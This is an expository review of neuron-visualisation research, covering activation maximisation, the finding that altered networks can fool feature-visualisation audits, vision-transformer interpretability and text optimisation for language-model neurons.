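*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for assessing neurons that doesn't require people to choose between two photographs. SemanticLens takes the photographs that most excite a neuron, crops them to the relevant part, and converts each patch into a vector with a model such as CLIP. It uses no synthesised images. From the similarities between the vectors, it computes how clear the neuron's common theme is and whether the patches fall into several unrelated groups.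 In tests with more than 218 crowd workers, these scores correlated with human judgements at above 0.74.

By these scores, neurons near the output were clearer in ResNets than in vision transformers. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that this is because ResNets set negative activations to zero, while vision transformers often use a smoother function that makes it easier to mix several concepts in one neuron. But their cropping method was not available for vision transformers, so they located the relevant areas with enlarged activation maps. Less precise cropping may therefore explain some of the difference in clarity.

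## Do the synthesised images show how a network handles ordinary pictures?

The experiments with participants tested what people learn from synthesised images, but not whether a network processes those images as it processes photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024, first posted in 2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues gave three reasons to doubt that it does. They altered networks so that the synthesised images became misleading, proved that the inputs that activate a neuron most and least do not determine its responses to other inputs, and compared the activations that synthesised images and photographs cause in an ordinary network.

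### Networks altered to mislead

Geirhos and colleagues call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change the image it produces for a unit without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data. They first made such a change in the last layer of GoogLeNet, which they call Inception-V1. Synthesised images look unlike photographs at every stage of the search, and a small added network learned to tell the two apart with 99.49% accuracy. The altered "feather" unit takes the original unit's value when this network classifies the input as a photograph, but takes the value of another unit, such as one that responds to doughnuts, when it classifies the input as synthesised. The search for feathers therefore produces a doughnut. With a small change to the method, the search could produce almost any picture, including the Mona Lisa.

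After they altered every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell from 69.146% to 68.744%, or about 200 more errors in 50,000 photographs. They attribute these errors to the switch occasionally mistaking one kind of input for the other. Testing on less familiar photographs would not have revealed the change either. On NINCO, a collection of pictures of objects that belong to none of ImageNet's classes, the altered network gave the same answer as the original for 98.62% of the pictures.

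Geirhos and colleagues also altered an inner layer of a ResNet-50 without using a classifier. They gave each unit an extra component that stays at zero until the unit's activation exceeds the highest level photographs had produced, and then takes over. All 512 units in the layer then yielded nearly the same synthesised image, and accuracy did not change. This method needs synthesised images that excite a unit more than any photograph does. In a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, however, the two kinds of picture produced more similar activations, and some units responded slightly more to a photograph than to their synthesised image. The component therefore had to take over at a lower activation, and accuracy fell slightly, from 63.924% to 63.784%.

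Suppose a company gives a regulator an altered network, and the regulator uses a published method to synthesise images from it. The regulator could not detect the alteration from the images or the network's accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that an outside auditor who did not train the network cannot rely on synthesised images. Small changes to the method would not have helped. When the researchers switched off the random shifts and rotations, the images changed substantially, but the added network still recognised them just as well.

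An auditor with full access has other ways to detect the manipulation. The added network is visible in the architecture, and the original feather and doughnut units still produce their own images. The photographs that most excite the altered unit would also show feathers, contradicting the doughnut in its synthesised image. But a determined company might defeat this last check, because other researchers have changed which photographs excite a unit most. Another group changed the synthesised images through further training. Geirhos and colleagues expect a contest like the one over adversarial examples, in which each defence leads to a new attack.

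### What a maximum leaves open

These alterations are possible because activation maximisation searches for only a single point of a function. Geirhos and colleagues formalised this in a theorem. They treat a neuron as a function $f$ that maps every input, with pixel values between 0 and 1, to an activation between 0 and 1. They assume that the synthesis works perfectly, so an observer knows the inputs $x_{\max}$ and $x_{\min}$ that produce the highest and lowest activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. The observer uses some rule to predict $f(x)$ for other inputs.

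One rule needs no pictures. Always guessing the midpoint between $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$ is never wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no rule can guarantee anything better. For every neuron $f$ and every rule, there is a function $f'$ with the same four values for which the rule's prediction $D$ is badly wrong somewhere:

$$\max_x\, |f'(x) - D(x)| \;\ge\; \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

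Two functions of a single number illustrate this:

$$f_1(x) = \max(0,\; 2x - 1), \qquad f_2(x) = \min(1,\; 2x)$$

Let $x$ measure how much a picture looks like a dog. Both functions are 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$, so both could give the observer the same pair of pictures. But at $x = 0.5$ the first, a strict dog detector, is still 0, while the second, a lenient one, is already 1. Any prediction for that input is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them, and the observer cannot tell whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Each function has a flat part, so it reaches one of its extremes at many inputs, but a very slight slope there would make both extremes unique and hardly change the values at 0.5.

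Knowing more about the neuron might rule out such lookalikes. The table shows which assumptions are enough. "No" means that for practically every function of that kind, the observer's rule fails on another of the same kind with the same extremes.

| What the observer knows about $f$ | Meaning | Can the observer predict $f(x)$, exactly or within a chosen error? | Can the observer tell whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
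|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any function | No | No |
| Neural network | A network can compute it | No | No |
| Trained neural network | It has the lowest average error on some distribution of data | No | No |
| Limited slope | It cannot change faster than a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| Piecewise affine | It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| Monotonic | It only rises, or only falls, as the inputs rise | No | No |
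| Convex | It never lies above the straight line between two of its points | No | No |
| Affine, several inputs | A weighted sum plus a constant | No | No |
| Affine, one input | A straight line | Yes | Yes |
| Constant | The same value everywhere | Yes | Yes |

The two dog detectors account for several rows because both only rise, consist of straight pieces and are easy to build from one or two neurons. They also show why limiting the slope can help. If a function of one number must climb from 0 to 1 with a slope of at most 1, it can only be the straight line $f(x) = x$. A slope limit of 2 allows both detectors again. For convex functions, the guaranteed error is a quarter of the range instead of half.

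The "No" for weighted sums is surprising, because when inputs had a fixed length, the best input for a linear neuron was a picture of its weights. Here each pixel only has to stay between 0 and 1, so the best input sets a pixel to 1 if its weight is positive and to 0 if it is negative, and doesn't show how large the weights are. For example, $x_1$ and $1 - x_2$ both have a minimum at $(0, 1)$ and a maximum at $(1, 0)$, but at $(1, 1)$ the first is 1 and the second is 0. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation during the search might make such functions predictable. The restrictions that distort synthesised images can therefore also add information, at least for very simple neurons.

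The row for trained networks requires only that the function be the best fit to *some* distribution of data, and the proof constructs a distribution to suit each function. The result therefore does not show that training on photographs produces both a strict and a lenient dog detector with the same synthesised image. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst-case result and leave open how often such pairs arise in practice, but they point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that ordinary training could easily learn.

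People in the earlier experiments predicted activations better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues reconcile this with the theorem by arguing that for every unit an observer reads correctly, there is a possible unit with the same images that the observer would read wrongly. That is true across all possible units, but the experiments used units from real networks, where misleading ones may be rare. The theorem therefore shows that synthesised images can't guarantee a correct reading, but they may still be useful for typical trained networks. It also gives no reason to prefer photographs, because two functions can share their ten strongest inputs and differ everywhere else.

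If simple functions are easier to predict from their extremes, people should find units that behave more simply easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 GoogLeNet units. For each unit, they started a search from photographs that strongly excite it. People had tended to do better in the earlier experiments on units whose gradient changed direction less over the first steps of the search (rank correlation −0.36 between the angle and their scores). But their scores showed no relation to how far the whole search departed from a straight line (0.02), and Geirhos and colleagues describe the evidence as very preliminary.

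### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether untampered networks process synthesised and ordinary pictures differently. They reasoned that a good synthesised image of a cat should activate roughly the same neurons throughout the network as photographs of cats do. They ran the test on GoogLeNet's output units because we know in advance which class each unit should respond to.

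For any two pictures, they listed all the activations in a layer and computed the rank correlation between the lists. It is 1 if both pictures rank the neurons in the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. They averaged this over pairs of photographs from the same class ($r_{\text{same}}$), pairs from different classes ($r_{\text{diff}}$), and pairs of a synthesised image and a photograph of its class ($r_{\text{syn}}$). Then they rescaled the result:

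$$S = \frac{r_{\text{syn}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the synthesised cat resembles a cat photograph as much as another cat photograph does, and a score of 0 that it resembles a cat photograph no more than a pizza photograph does. For example, if the three correlations were 0.30, 0.20 and 0.21 in the order above, the score would be 0.1.

They estimated that comparing all classes in all 138 layers and sub-layers would take about 1,800 years. So they chose ten classes at random, synthesised ten images for each using the method from *Feature Visualization*, and compared a sample of the pairs.

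The score stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity showed the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a synthesised image may differ from photographs in low-level features such as edges, but argue that it should at least resemble them in the middle layers, where the network begins to respond to parts of objects. The late rise is weak evidence that the network processes the two kinds of image alike, because the search maximises a unit in the last layer, which makes some agreement just before that layer almost inevitable.

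The unfamiliarity of a new kind of object is not enough to explain why synthesised images resembled ImageNet photographs so little. The same correlations were computed for photographs from NINCO, whose classes the network had never learned. Two NINCO photographs of the same class resembled each other much more than synthesised images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers.

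Other features of the test may exaggerate the difference. The lists keep every position separate, so if a synthesised image has cat eyes in a corner and the photograph has them in the middle, the correlation does not count this as a match, even though the same channel is active in both. Photographs usually show one central object, whereas the recipe tends to scatter fragments. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would remove this effect. The score is also hard to interpret in layers where photographs of the same class are barely more alike than photographs of different classes, because the denominator is close to zero. Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers where this difference was below 0.01.

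Photographs of airplanes also tend to share a blue sky, which raises $r_{\text{same}}$ even if the airplane unit doesn't use the sky, so a synthesised image that correctly leaves it out scores lower. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a misleading image can also pass the test. For example, a unit might detect grass while its synthesised image shows a realistic cow on grass. They regard passing as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method, though the airplane example suggests that it is not strictly necessary either. Still, a missing sky could hardly lower the score to almost 0 if the network processed the airplane itself normally.

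The result is strong evidence against reading these images as a record of how GoogLeNet recognises a class. It is weaker evidence about the channels inside the network, which the test did not cover, and it provides no direct evidence about other networks. Olah and colleagues warned in 2017 that synthesised images alone would never give a fully satisfactory understanding, and advised combining them with other tools, including dataset examples. Their case for curve detectors also rests on photographs, drawn curves and the network's weights, so it would largely hold even if the synthesised images were worthless. In a one-page summary of their work, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend synthesised images for forming hypotheses, but not for confirming them.

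### Newer methods and transformers

Geirhos and colleagues asked anyone who proposes a new method to run the similarity test on it. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) did so for images that start from a photograph $x_0$ instead of static. The search raises the activation $a$ of the chosen unit but pays a penalty for moving away from the activations that the photograph causes in an earlier layer $\ell$:

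$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\; a(x) - \lambda\, \| f_\ell(x) - f_\ell(x_0) \|$$

Here $f_\ell$ stands for all the activations in layer $\ell$. Conventional synthesised images again did poorly. The images that started from photographs resembled photographs of the class even more closely than those photographs resembled one another. This is partly because the penalty directly favours activations like those of a photograph. Without it, the images drifted back towards conventional synthesised images. But the method does not simply copy the starting photograph, since a very strong penalty, which keeps the image closest to that photograph, lowered the scores in later layers.

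Images made in this way can also mislead. When the search for "school bus" started from a photograph of an iguana, it added school-bus features, although "school bus" was among the lowest-scoring classes for that photograph. Such an image shows features that would raise the score, but they may be absent from the original photograph. *Feature Accentuation* therefore displays the changes only in areas that contributed to the unit's activation in the original.

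VITAL should do well for a similar reason, since it matches the activations of real images, but Görgün and colleagues did not include the test in their main results. In a related comparison, they projected activations from the second-to-last layer onto a plane for five dog breeds. The images from the Fourier recipe clustered together, away from all the photographs, while each VITAL image lay among the photographs of its breed. This comparison covers only one late layer, whereas the problem in GoogLeNet was in the earlier layers.

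Zhou and colleagues give a more general reason why a maximised image may be unlike ordinary pictures. In a space with many dimensions, even the most probable point can be very untypical. If each of the 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels came independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable image would have 0 everywhere and so a length of 0. Yet almost every image drawn at random would have a length close to $\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$. A search for the best image moves towards the peak and can miss the region where nearly all the examples lie.

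*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) used a model that predicts brain activity from the activations of V-JEPA 2, a video transformer. An optimised image raised the predicted response of a face-responsive brain area about four times as much as a photograph of a face did. The article cautions that this does not mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense. The strong response also does not show whether the two pictures activated the same neurons earlier in the model.

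Researchers do not yet appear to have published results from the similarity test on transformers, but there is some support for the idea behind it. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) identified the connections that matter for recognising each class in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and measured how many of them two classes share. Two breeds of corgi shared far more connections than a corgi and a revolver did, and the revolver overlapped most with rifles. Related photographs therefore seem to take similar routes through a vision transformer too, so it would make sense to test whether synthesised images follow the same routes.

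## Do the same methods work on vision transformers?

Activation maximisation needs only a gradient from an activation back to the pixels, which vision transformers provide just as convolutional networks do. But the recipes developed for GoogLeNet gave mostly incoherent images when researchers applied them to transformers unchanged. In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) got readable images after changing both the random alterations used in the search and the numbers they maximised.

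### Which numbers to maximise

A transformer neuron has one activation per patch. Ghiasi and colleagues add up these activations and maximise the sum:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\; \sum_{k=1}^{8}\Big[\sum_{p} a_{\ell,i,p}(\tau_k(x)) - \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(\tau_k(x))\Big]$$

Here $a_{\ell,i,p}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in block $\ell$ at patch $p$, TV is the total variation, and each $\tau_k$ is a different random alteration of the image. At each of 400 steps, the program makes eight altered copies of the image. It shifts each copy by up to 32 pixels, changes the contrast and brightness of its colour channels at random, and adds separate random noise to every pixel. The standard deviation of the noise starts at 0.5 and shrinks to zero by the last step.

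Ghiasi and colleagues took most of their examples from ViT-B/16, which has 12 blocks, with 3,072 neurons in each feed-forward layer and 768 numbers per patch everywhere else. When they maximised single numbers in the queries, keys or values, they got high-frequency patterns that looked much the same in early and late blocks. The vectors that enter the attention layers gave roughly meaningful images in early blocks but not in later ones. The feed-forward neurons gave much more readable images. The same approach worked on other transformer designs, 38 models in all.

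They suspect that width explains the difference. With only 768 numbers to hold everything the network knows about a patch, each number has to take part in many concepts, whereas 3,072 neurons leave room to keep concepts apart. But the feed-forward neurons also pass through a nonlinearity, here GELU, a smooth version of replacing negative values with zero. Queries and keys do not. Like the residual stream, they have no special coordinates, because they affect the network only through their products, and for any rotation $R$

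$$(QR)(KR)^{T} = Q\,R R^{T} K^{T} = Q K^{T}$$

The comparison between 768 and 3,072 changes the width and the nonlinearity together and cannot show which of them matters.

### From textures to objects

In ViT-B/32, which uses larger patches, the synthesised images show edges and textures in early blocks, then parts, and finally whole objects. Researchers had found the same order in convolutional networks. Ghiasi and colleagues put the ImageNet photographs that most strongly activate a neuron next to its synthesised image and a map of the neuron's activation at each patch. The image for one neuron in block 5 looks like gravel, and its top photograph shows a lizard on a gravel road. The map is bright on nearly all the gravel and dark on the lizard. A neuron in block 6 responds to grass and snow around a wolf but not to the wolf.

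The maps rule out some wrong interpretations, such as that one neuron detects lizards and another detects wolves, which the photographs alone might have suggested. The evidence for the order of the layers is weaker because it comes from the researchers' own inspection of the images, without counts of labelled concepts like those Bau, Zhou and colleagues had collected for AlexNet.

More surprisingly, some neurons in transformers trained as part of CLIP seem to respond to objects that look quite different but share a theme. The synthesised image for one neuron in layer 10 resembles skulls and tombstones, and the photographs that activate it most include bloody weapons, zombies and skeletons, all related to morbidity. Another synthesised image shows a disco ball, and the matching photographs show loudspeakers, a record player and a performer, all related to music. Other neurons seem to respond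 to a view from above, or to several pictures placed side by side, as in a before-and-after comparison.

Ghiasi and colleagues did not find neurons that respond to themes when they studied transformers trained only to classify images. They attribute CLIP's theme neurons to its captions, which describe much more than an object's class. The convolutional version of CLIP also has such neurons, so they don't require attention. The evidence for each theme is still only the few photographs that activate the neuron most strongly. For one neuron, these photographs suggest that it responds to many copies of any object. A viewer who saw only its synthesised image, which shows a crowd of people, would probably have called it a crowd detector.

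### The dispute over noise

Zimmermann and colleagues rejected this method as effectively a random search, although they followed Ghiasi and colleagues in testing only feed-forward layers. When they removed or reduced the noise, the images became unintelligible again. They thought there was no generally accepted method for synthesising images for transformers.

"Random search" seems too strong, because every step still follows a gradient. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies gives the gradient of a smoothed activation:

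$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[\nabla a(x+\varepsilon)\big] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[a(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

Suppose the activation is a function of a single number, $a(x) = x + 0.1\sin(100x)$, which rises steadily with a small, fast ripple. The ripple barely affects the activation, but it makes the slope swing between $-9$ and $11$ and so determines the direction of almost every step. Averaging over copies of $x$ with added noise of standard deviation 0.05 shrinks the ripple by a factor of about 270,000 and leaves a slope of almost exactly 1, so the search can follow the overall rise. The real method estimates this average only roughly, from eight copies per step, but it still has much more information about which way to move than a random search.

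A weaker form of the objection still matters. If an image is readable only when the noise is strong, it shows what excites a smoothed version of the neuron, and the researcher chooses how much to smooth. The noise disappears by the end of the search, so the last steps follow the real activation, but by then the earlier steps have largely determined what the image shows. The random shifts in the GoogLeNet recipe raise the same problem.

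The trouble is also probably not specific to transformers. Fel and colleagues found that the Fourier recipe failed on a deep convolutional network, ResNet50V2, as well as on a vision transformer. They suspect that favouring low frequencies at the start no longer holds back high ones in very deep networks. With MACO, they made images for channels in blocks 1, 2, 6 and 10 of FlexiViT, a transformer that accepts different patch sizes. Their numerical scores cover only output classes and, according to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), so does their experiment with 191 participants. Neither measures how well the images describe neurons inside a transformer.

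Görgün and colleagues make the broadest comparison of architectures. The table shows how often CLIP recognised the intended class in images made for the output classes of five networks and in photographs that each network had classified correctly.

| Network | Type | Fourier recipe | MACO | VITAL | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Convolutional | 6.7% | 12.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
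| DenseNet121 | Convolutional | 4.9% | 9.3% | 58.7% | 70.6% |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 2.8% | 7.2% | 63.5% | 65.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 1.7% | 3.9% | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L/32 | Transformer | 10.3% | 17.5% | 56.0% | 65.8% |

The two older methods do badly on all five networks. Both their best and worst results come from transformers, which differ mainly in patch size. The CLIP model used to evaluate the images has 32-pixel patches, as ViT-L/32 does, which may favour that network. Even so, nothing in the table suggests that attention makes output classes harder to visualise than convolution does. Much of the difficulty researchers had with transformers probably came from a weakness in the methods that was not apparent on older, shallower convolutional networks.

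### Single dimensions of the residual stream

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) later used a target that Ghiasi and colleagues had found hard to interpret. Their paper, *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, compares ViT-B/16 with three convolutional networks. For the transformer, they maximised the sum over all tokens of one of the 768 dimensions of the residual stream after a given block. They optimised the image in Fourier coordinates for 1,000 steps, with random shifts, rotations and changes of scale but without the strong noise.

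For layers 1 and 2, Zhu and Cangelosi describe fine dots, lines and stripes, some resembling woven fabric. Layers 3 and 4 gave more structured groupings, and layer 5 gave complex patterns that extended across the image. They conclude that transformers form holistic representations earlier than convolutional networks do, though people find these representations harder to interpret.

The images do not contradict the earlier failure, because Zhu and Cangelosi show inner dimensions only for the first five layers and the failures came deeper in the network. Ghiasi and colleagues had also found roughly meaningful images at the input to the early attention layers. Zhu and Cangelosi report that optimisation becomes harder as models grow, especially for large transformers. An informal web article, *Transformer and Mixer Features*, also shows patterned images for single numbers in the output of the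 feed-forward layers of two vision transformers. The vector is narrow again at that point, so narrow layers can produce patterns, at least in some blocks.

The patterns may not describe what the network detects. Zhu and Cangelosi judged them by eye and showed no dataset examples or results from tests with participants. Fine, regular dots could reflect a real preference for texture, the grid of patches, or the excess of high frequencies that Fel and colleagues measured when they used the Fourier recipe on a transformer. An image that nobody can interpret is poor evidence of abstraction. The transformer is also the largest of the four networks, which range from 4.2 million to 86 million weights, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of attention from those of size.

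Ghiasi and colleagues have better evidence, because they checked each image against photographs and activation maps. But they also judged readability by eye, and no study appears to have compared the two kinds of target using the same search and the same human raters.

### Why the activations stay in place

The maps of gravel and snow are surprising for a transformer because, in most blocks, a neuron's activation at a patch seems to reflect what is in that patch. Attention can reach every patch from the first block on, so the activation at the lizard's patch could instead reflect gravel elsewhere in the photograph. An early convolutional neuron has a small receptive field, so its activation can depend on only one part of the image.

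Ghiasi and colleagues tested this with the photographs that excited each neuron most. They blacked out all patches where the neuron was inactive, then a growing share of the active ones. If each activation depends on its own patch, blacking out half of the active patches should leave about half of the activations. It roughly did in every block except the last. *Transformer and Mixer Features* reports a similar result for synthesised images. When the search maximised a neuron's activation at only one patch, the image changed mainly in that patch. But in an MLP-Mixer, which mixes patches with ordinary feed-forward layers instead of attention, the pattern often spread over the whole image.

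In the last block, a neuron that responds to shopping carts is active almost evenly across the photograph. To find out what the last block does, Ghiasi and colleagues examined the class token, an extra token that doesn't represent any patch. ViT-B/16 uses this token's final vector to classify the image. In one experiment, they kept the token separate from the patches until the last block, then inserted a fixed version computed without any image. In another, they applied the final classifier, without retraining it, to each patch's vector instead of the class token's.

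| ViT-B/16 on ImageNet | Correct class ranked first | Correct class in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 84.20% | 97.16% |
| Class token kept apart until the last block | 78.61% | 94.18% |
| Classifier applied to a patch, average over patches | 75.75% | 90.99% |
| Classifier applied to a patch, best patch | 80.16% | 95.65% |

Accuracy falls by fewer than six percentage points when the class token interacts with the image patches only in the last block, so the token can get most of the information it needs there. The classifier also works on nearly any patch, which means that the last block spreads information about the whole image to all of them. Ghiasi and colleagues compare this to the averaging step at the end of a convolutional network, except that the transformer has learned it. They also infer that all the patches then hold roughly identical information, but the accuracies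 don't show this, because two patches can produce the same class and differ in everything else.

This contradicts an earlier result. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found that even in the last block each token away from the edge of the image was most similar to its own patch. Simple classifiers they trained on single tokens did poorly in a standard ViT-B/32. When they trained the same kind of network to classify from the average of all tokens instead of a class token, the tokens were less tied to their positions and the single-token classifiers did well.

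A vector can resemble its patch and still contain the class, so the similarity measurements are compatible with the table. The results for single tokens are harder to reconcile. Raghu and colleagues mainly used networks with a different patch size, trained on JFT-300M, a collection of 300 million images. The difference in training may explain the disagreement, but neither group tested the other's models.

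Locality before the last block also has exceptions. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) examined a larger CLIP transformer with 500 drawings of coloured shapes. One unit in layer 16 of 24 responded to both circles and squares, but its map was bright well beyond the shapes. They suggest that repeated attention had moved information between tokens, or that the network was using background patches to collect it. They recorded the output of the feed-forward layer, not the wider layer inside it, so the type of unit could also explain the difference.

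### Comparing whole layers

Raghu and colleagues compared six networks, two ResNets and four vision transformers, without interpreting any single neuron. For each layer, they ran a set of images through the network and made a table $K$ with one entry for every pair of images, which is large if the two images produce similar activations. After centring the tables of two layers, they compared them:

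$$\mathrm{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{K' \cdot L'}{\|K'\|\,\|L'\|}$$

This is the cosine between the two tables, each written as one long list. It is 1 if both layers treat the same images as similar, even if the layers have different numbers of neurons.

Rotating all the neurons of a layer leaves the table unchanged. Two layers can therefore score 1 even if every neuron in one matches a concept and no neuron in the other does. When Bau, Zhou and colleagues rotated AlexNet's last convolutional layer, it lost most of its concepts, but the original and rotated layers would still have scored 1. The score can show where in a network information changes, but not whether single neurons are readable.

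Early and late layers were much more alike in the transformers than in the ResNets, where they differed clearly. The lower half of a ResNet resembled only about the lowest quarter of a transformer, and its upper half resembled roughly the next third. The transformer's final third had no close counterpart in the ResNet. A transformer thus seems to need only a few blocks to form representations similar to those a ResNet forms over many layers.

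Part of the reason is that the early layers already have access to the whole image. Each attention layer has several heads, which compute their attention weights separately. In the first layers, some heads attended mainly to nearby patches and others to distant ones. The output of the most local heads was most similar to that of a ResNet's early layers, and the similarity fell steadily as Raghu and colleagues included heads that attended to more distant patches.

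The residual stream explains much of the uniformity across layers, since each block only adds to what is already there. Raghu and colleagues divided the length of the vector carried forward by the length of what a block added, and found a much higher ratio in the transformers than in a ResNet. They then trained transformers with the skip connection removed from one block. The layers before that block no longer resembled the layers after it, and removing the connection from a middle block lowered accuracy by four percentage points. This is stronger evidence than comparing finished networks, because they changed only one part of the design.

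The direct path may also explain why activations stay in place. In the second half of the network, the patch vectors passed through almost unchanged, while the blocks mainly changed the class token. Raghu and colleagues also measured how strongly each pixel influenced a token, and found that tokens depended strongly on their own patches. This dependence was much weaker in the output of the attention layers before the network added that output to the stream.

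### Annotating features in every layer

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives the most systematic account of what transformers represent at each depth. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of a supervised vision transformer, CLIP and DINOv2, then described and sorted 200 latents per layer by hand, about 6,600 in total. They didn't use synthesised images, and they mostly studied latents instead of neurons.

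Early latents mostly responded to colours, lines and other small patterns, and later ones to objects and other meaningful content. This progression was similar in all three networks. One latent in the first layer detected L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fell within a single patch. A latent in layer 5 responded to the foreheads of many different animals. The researchers also traced which latents contributed to "Granny Smith" and found mainly green colour up to layer 5, round shapes from layer 6, round fruit in layer 8 and a latent for this kind of apple in layer 9.

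To measure how clear the latents were, the researchers rated 640 displays per layer without knowing whether each showed a latent or a raw neuron. They gave 1 point for an interpretable display, half a point for a doubtful one and none otherwise. Sixteen students without expertise in the field did the same. Both groups found the latents clearer than the neurons in every layer. The autoencoders worked on the residual stream, so the raw neurons were presumably single dimensions of that stream, which Ghiasi and colleagues had also found hard to interpret. The result is therefore weaker evidence about the feed-forward neurons.

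Scores were higher in early and late layers than in the middle. The researchers attribute this to the many middle latents that represent things that are hard to name, such as the narrow space between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene. This is plausible, but the displays may also contribute. A small set of strongly activating patches shows a colour well but is poor at showing a relation between distant parts of an image. The low scores therefore do not show that the middle layers lack structure.

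The choice of display mattered in the early layers. A latent there may fire at only one patch in a photograph, so researchers who looked at whole photographs could easily have judged it meaningless. When they saw the patch itself, the pattern was often obvious. Transformers' reputation for being unreadable may therefore come partly from displays designed for late convolutional channels.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* rejects synthesised images, arguing that they are less effective than real ones and tend to be less interpretable in vision transformers. The studies it cites as evidence, by Borowski and colleagues and by Geirhos and colleagues, tested convolutional networks. No one seems to have compared synthesised images with photographs for transformers yet.

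The researchers also checked whether the network uses some of the latents. Photographs of freight cars often show graffiti, and a graffiti latent contributed to the "freight car" score. They ablated one such misleading latent for each of seven classes. Overall accuracy hardly changed (84.9% to 84.8%), and the network got better at telling photographs of the class from photographs of the accompanying object alone (AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904).

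### Architecture, training data and objective

Some differences from convolutional networks come from the design of a transformer. The corner detector fails at the border between two patches because the network cuts the image into patches. Latents that respond to a particular row, column or patch, whatever it shows, depend on the position codes that a transformer adds to its tokens. But the same study also found latents for curves that together covered the full range of angles. The network built them from detectors for contrasts and then lines, much as GoogLeNet does, so this sequence does not require convolution.

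Other apparent effects of architecture depend on the amount of training data. Raghu and colleagues found that ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 had local attention heads in their first layers after training on JFT-300M, but not after training on ImageNet alone. Large transformers need many images to learn the local processing that is built into convolutional networks. With 3% of JFT-300M, the early layers already resembled those of a network trained on the whole dataset, but the later layers needed more data. *Understanding Why ViT Trains Badly on Small Datasets* (2023) reports that the similarity between a transformer's layers and a ResNet's also changed considerably when the transformer was trained on small datasets.

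The training objective also matters. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) summarises earlier comparisons in which supervised networks concentrated information about classes in their later layers, while networks trained without labels spread different kinds of information across all their layers. Zimmermann and colleagues suggested that CLIP's larger collection of training images might make its later layers easier to interpret. But CLIP also learned from captions instead of class labels, and either difference could have produced the trend.

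The same problem affects a comparison that seems to favour the transformer. Ghiasi and colleagues covered the main object in ImageNet photographs and measured how much of its top-five accuracy each network kept. ViT-B/16 kept 31.6% and ResNet-50 18.7%. With the background covered instead, the figures were 95.6% and 89.7%. The transformers also lost less accuracy when the researchers removed fine detail from the images. However, Ghiasi and colleagues used ready-made networks from public collections rather than training both architectures in the same way. The boxes marking the objects were also rectangular, so some background remained visible around the object and may have helped the transformers more. To attribute the difference to attention, researchers would need to train both kinds of network on the same images with the same objective.

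## Can a text be made that excites a neuron in a language model?

GoogLeNet and vision transformers both take pixels, so researchers could search for images that excite a neuron in much the same way. That search uses gradient ascent, which depends on changing the input in small steps, but language models take text. As Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) explain in *What does BERT dream of?*, a pixel can turn from green to red gradually, with a colour at every step, but there is nothing between the words "green" and "red".

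The search can still use the gradient to change each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token. In BERT, a transformer that Google published in 2018, this vector has 768 numbers. But once the search has changed the vector, it usually no longer matches the embedding of any token. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) calls such vectors "soft tokens", as opposed to the discrete tokens of the vocabulary.

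### Searching between the words

In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) optimised the vectors freely and then replaced each one with the nearest word, which is the simplest solution. Their model was a small recurrent network, not a transformer, trained on about 566,000 image captions. The optimised vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest word, and these words excited the neurons less than the best phrases from the captions did.

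They also tried giving every word in the vocabulary a weight and feeding the network the weighted average of the embeddings. The weights can change gradually, but the neuron may then respond to mixtures that no text contains. Suppose two words have the embeddings $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and a neuron computes $\min(x_1, x_2)$. An equal mixture gives an activation of 0.5, but the activation falls to 0 when the mixture is replaced with either word, as it must be to produce text.

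The method that worked, the Gumbel-softmax, pushes the mixture towards a single word during the search:

$$p = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\log q + g}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $q$ holds the current weights, $g$ is random noise and $\tau$ is a temperature that falls during the search. Without the noise, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are unchanged at $\tau = 1$ but become 0.98 and 0.02 at $\tau = 0.1$. For one neuron, the best caption phrase, "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", gave an activation of 48.4, while the search found a list of words, including "calzone" and "pizzas", that reached 64.5. The search also showed that a neuron for the word "race" responded to both horses and motorcycles, whereas the best caption phrase mentioned only horses.

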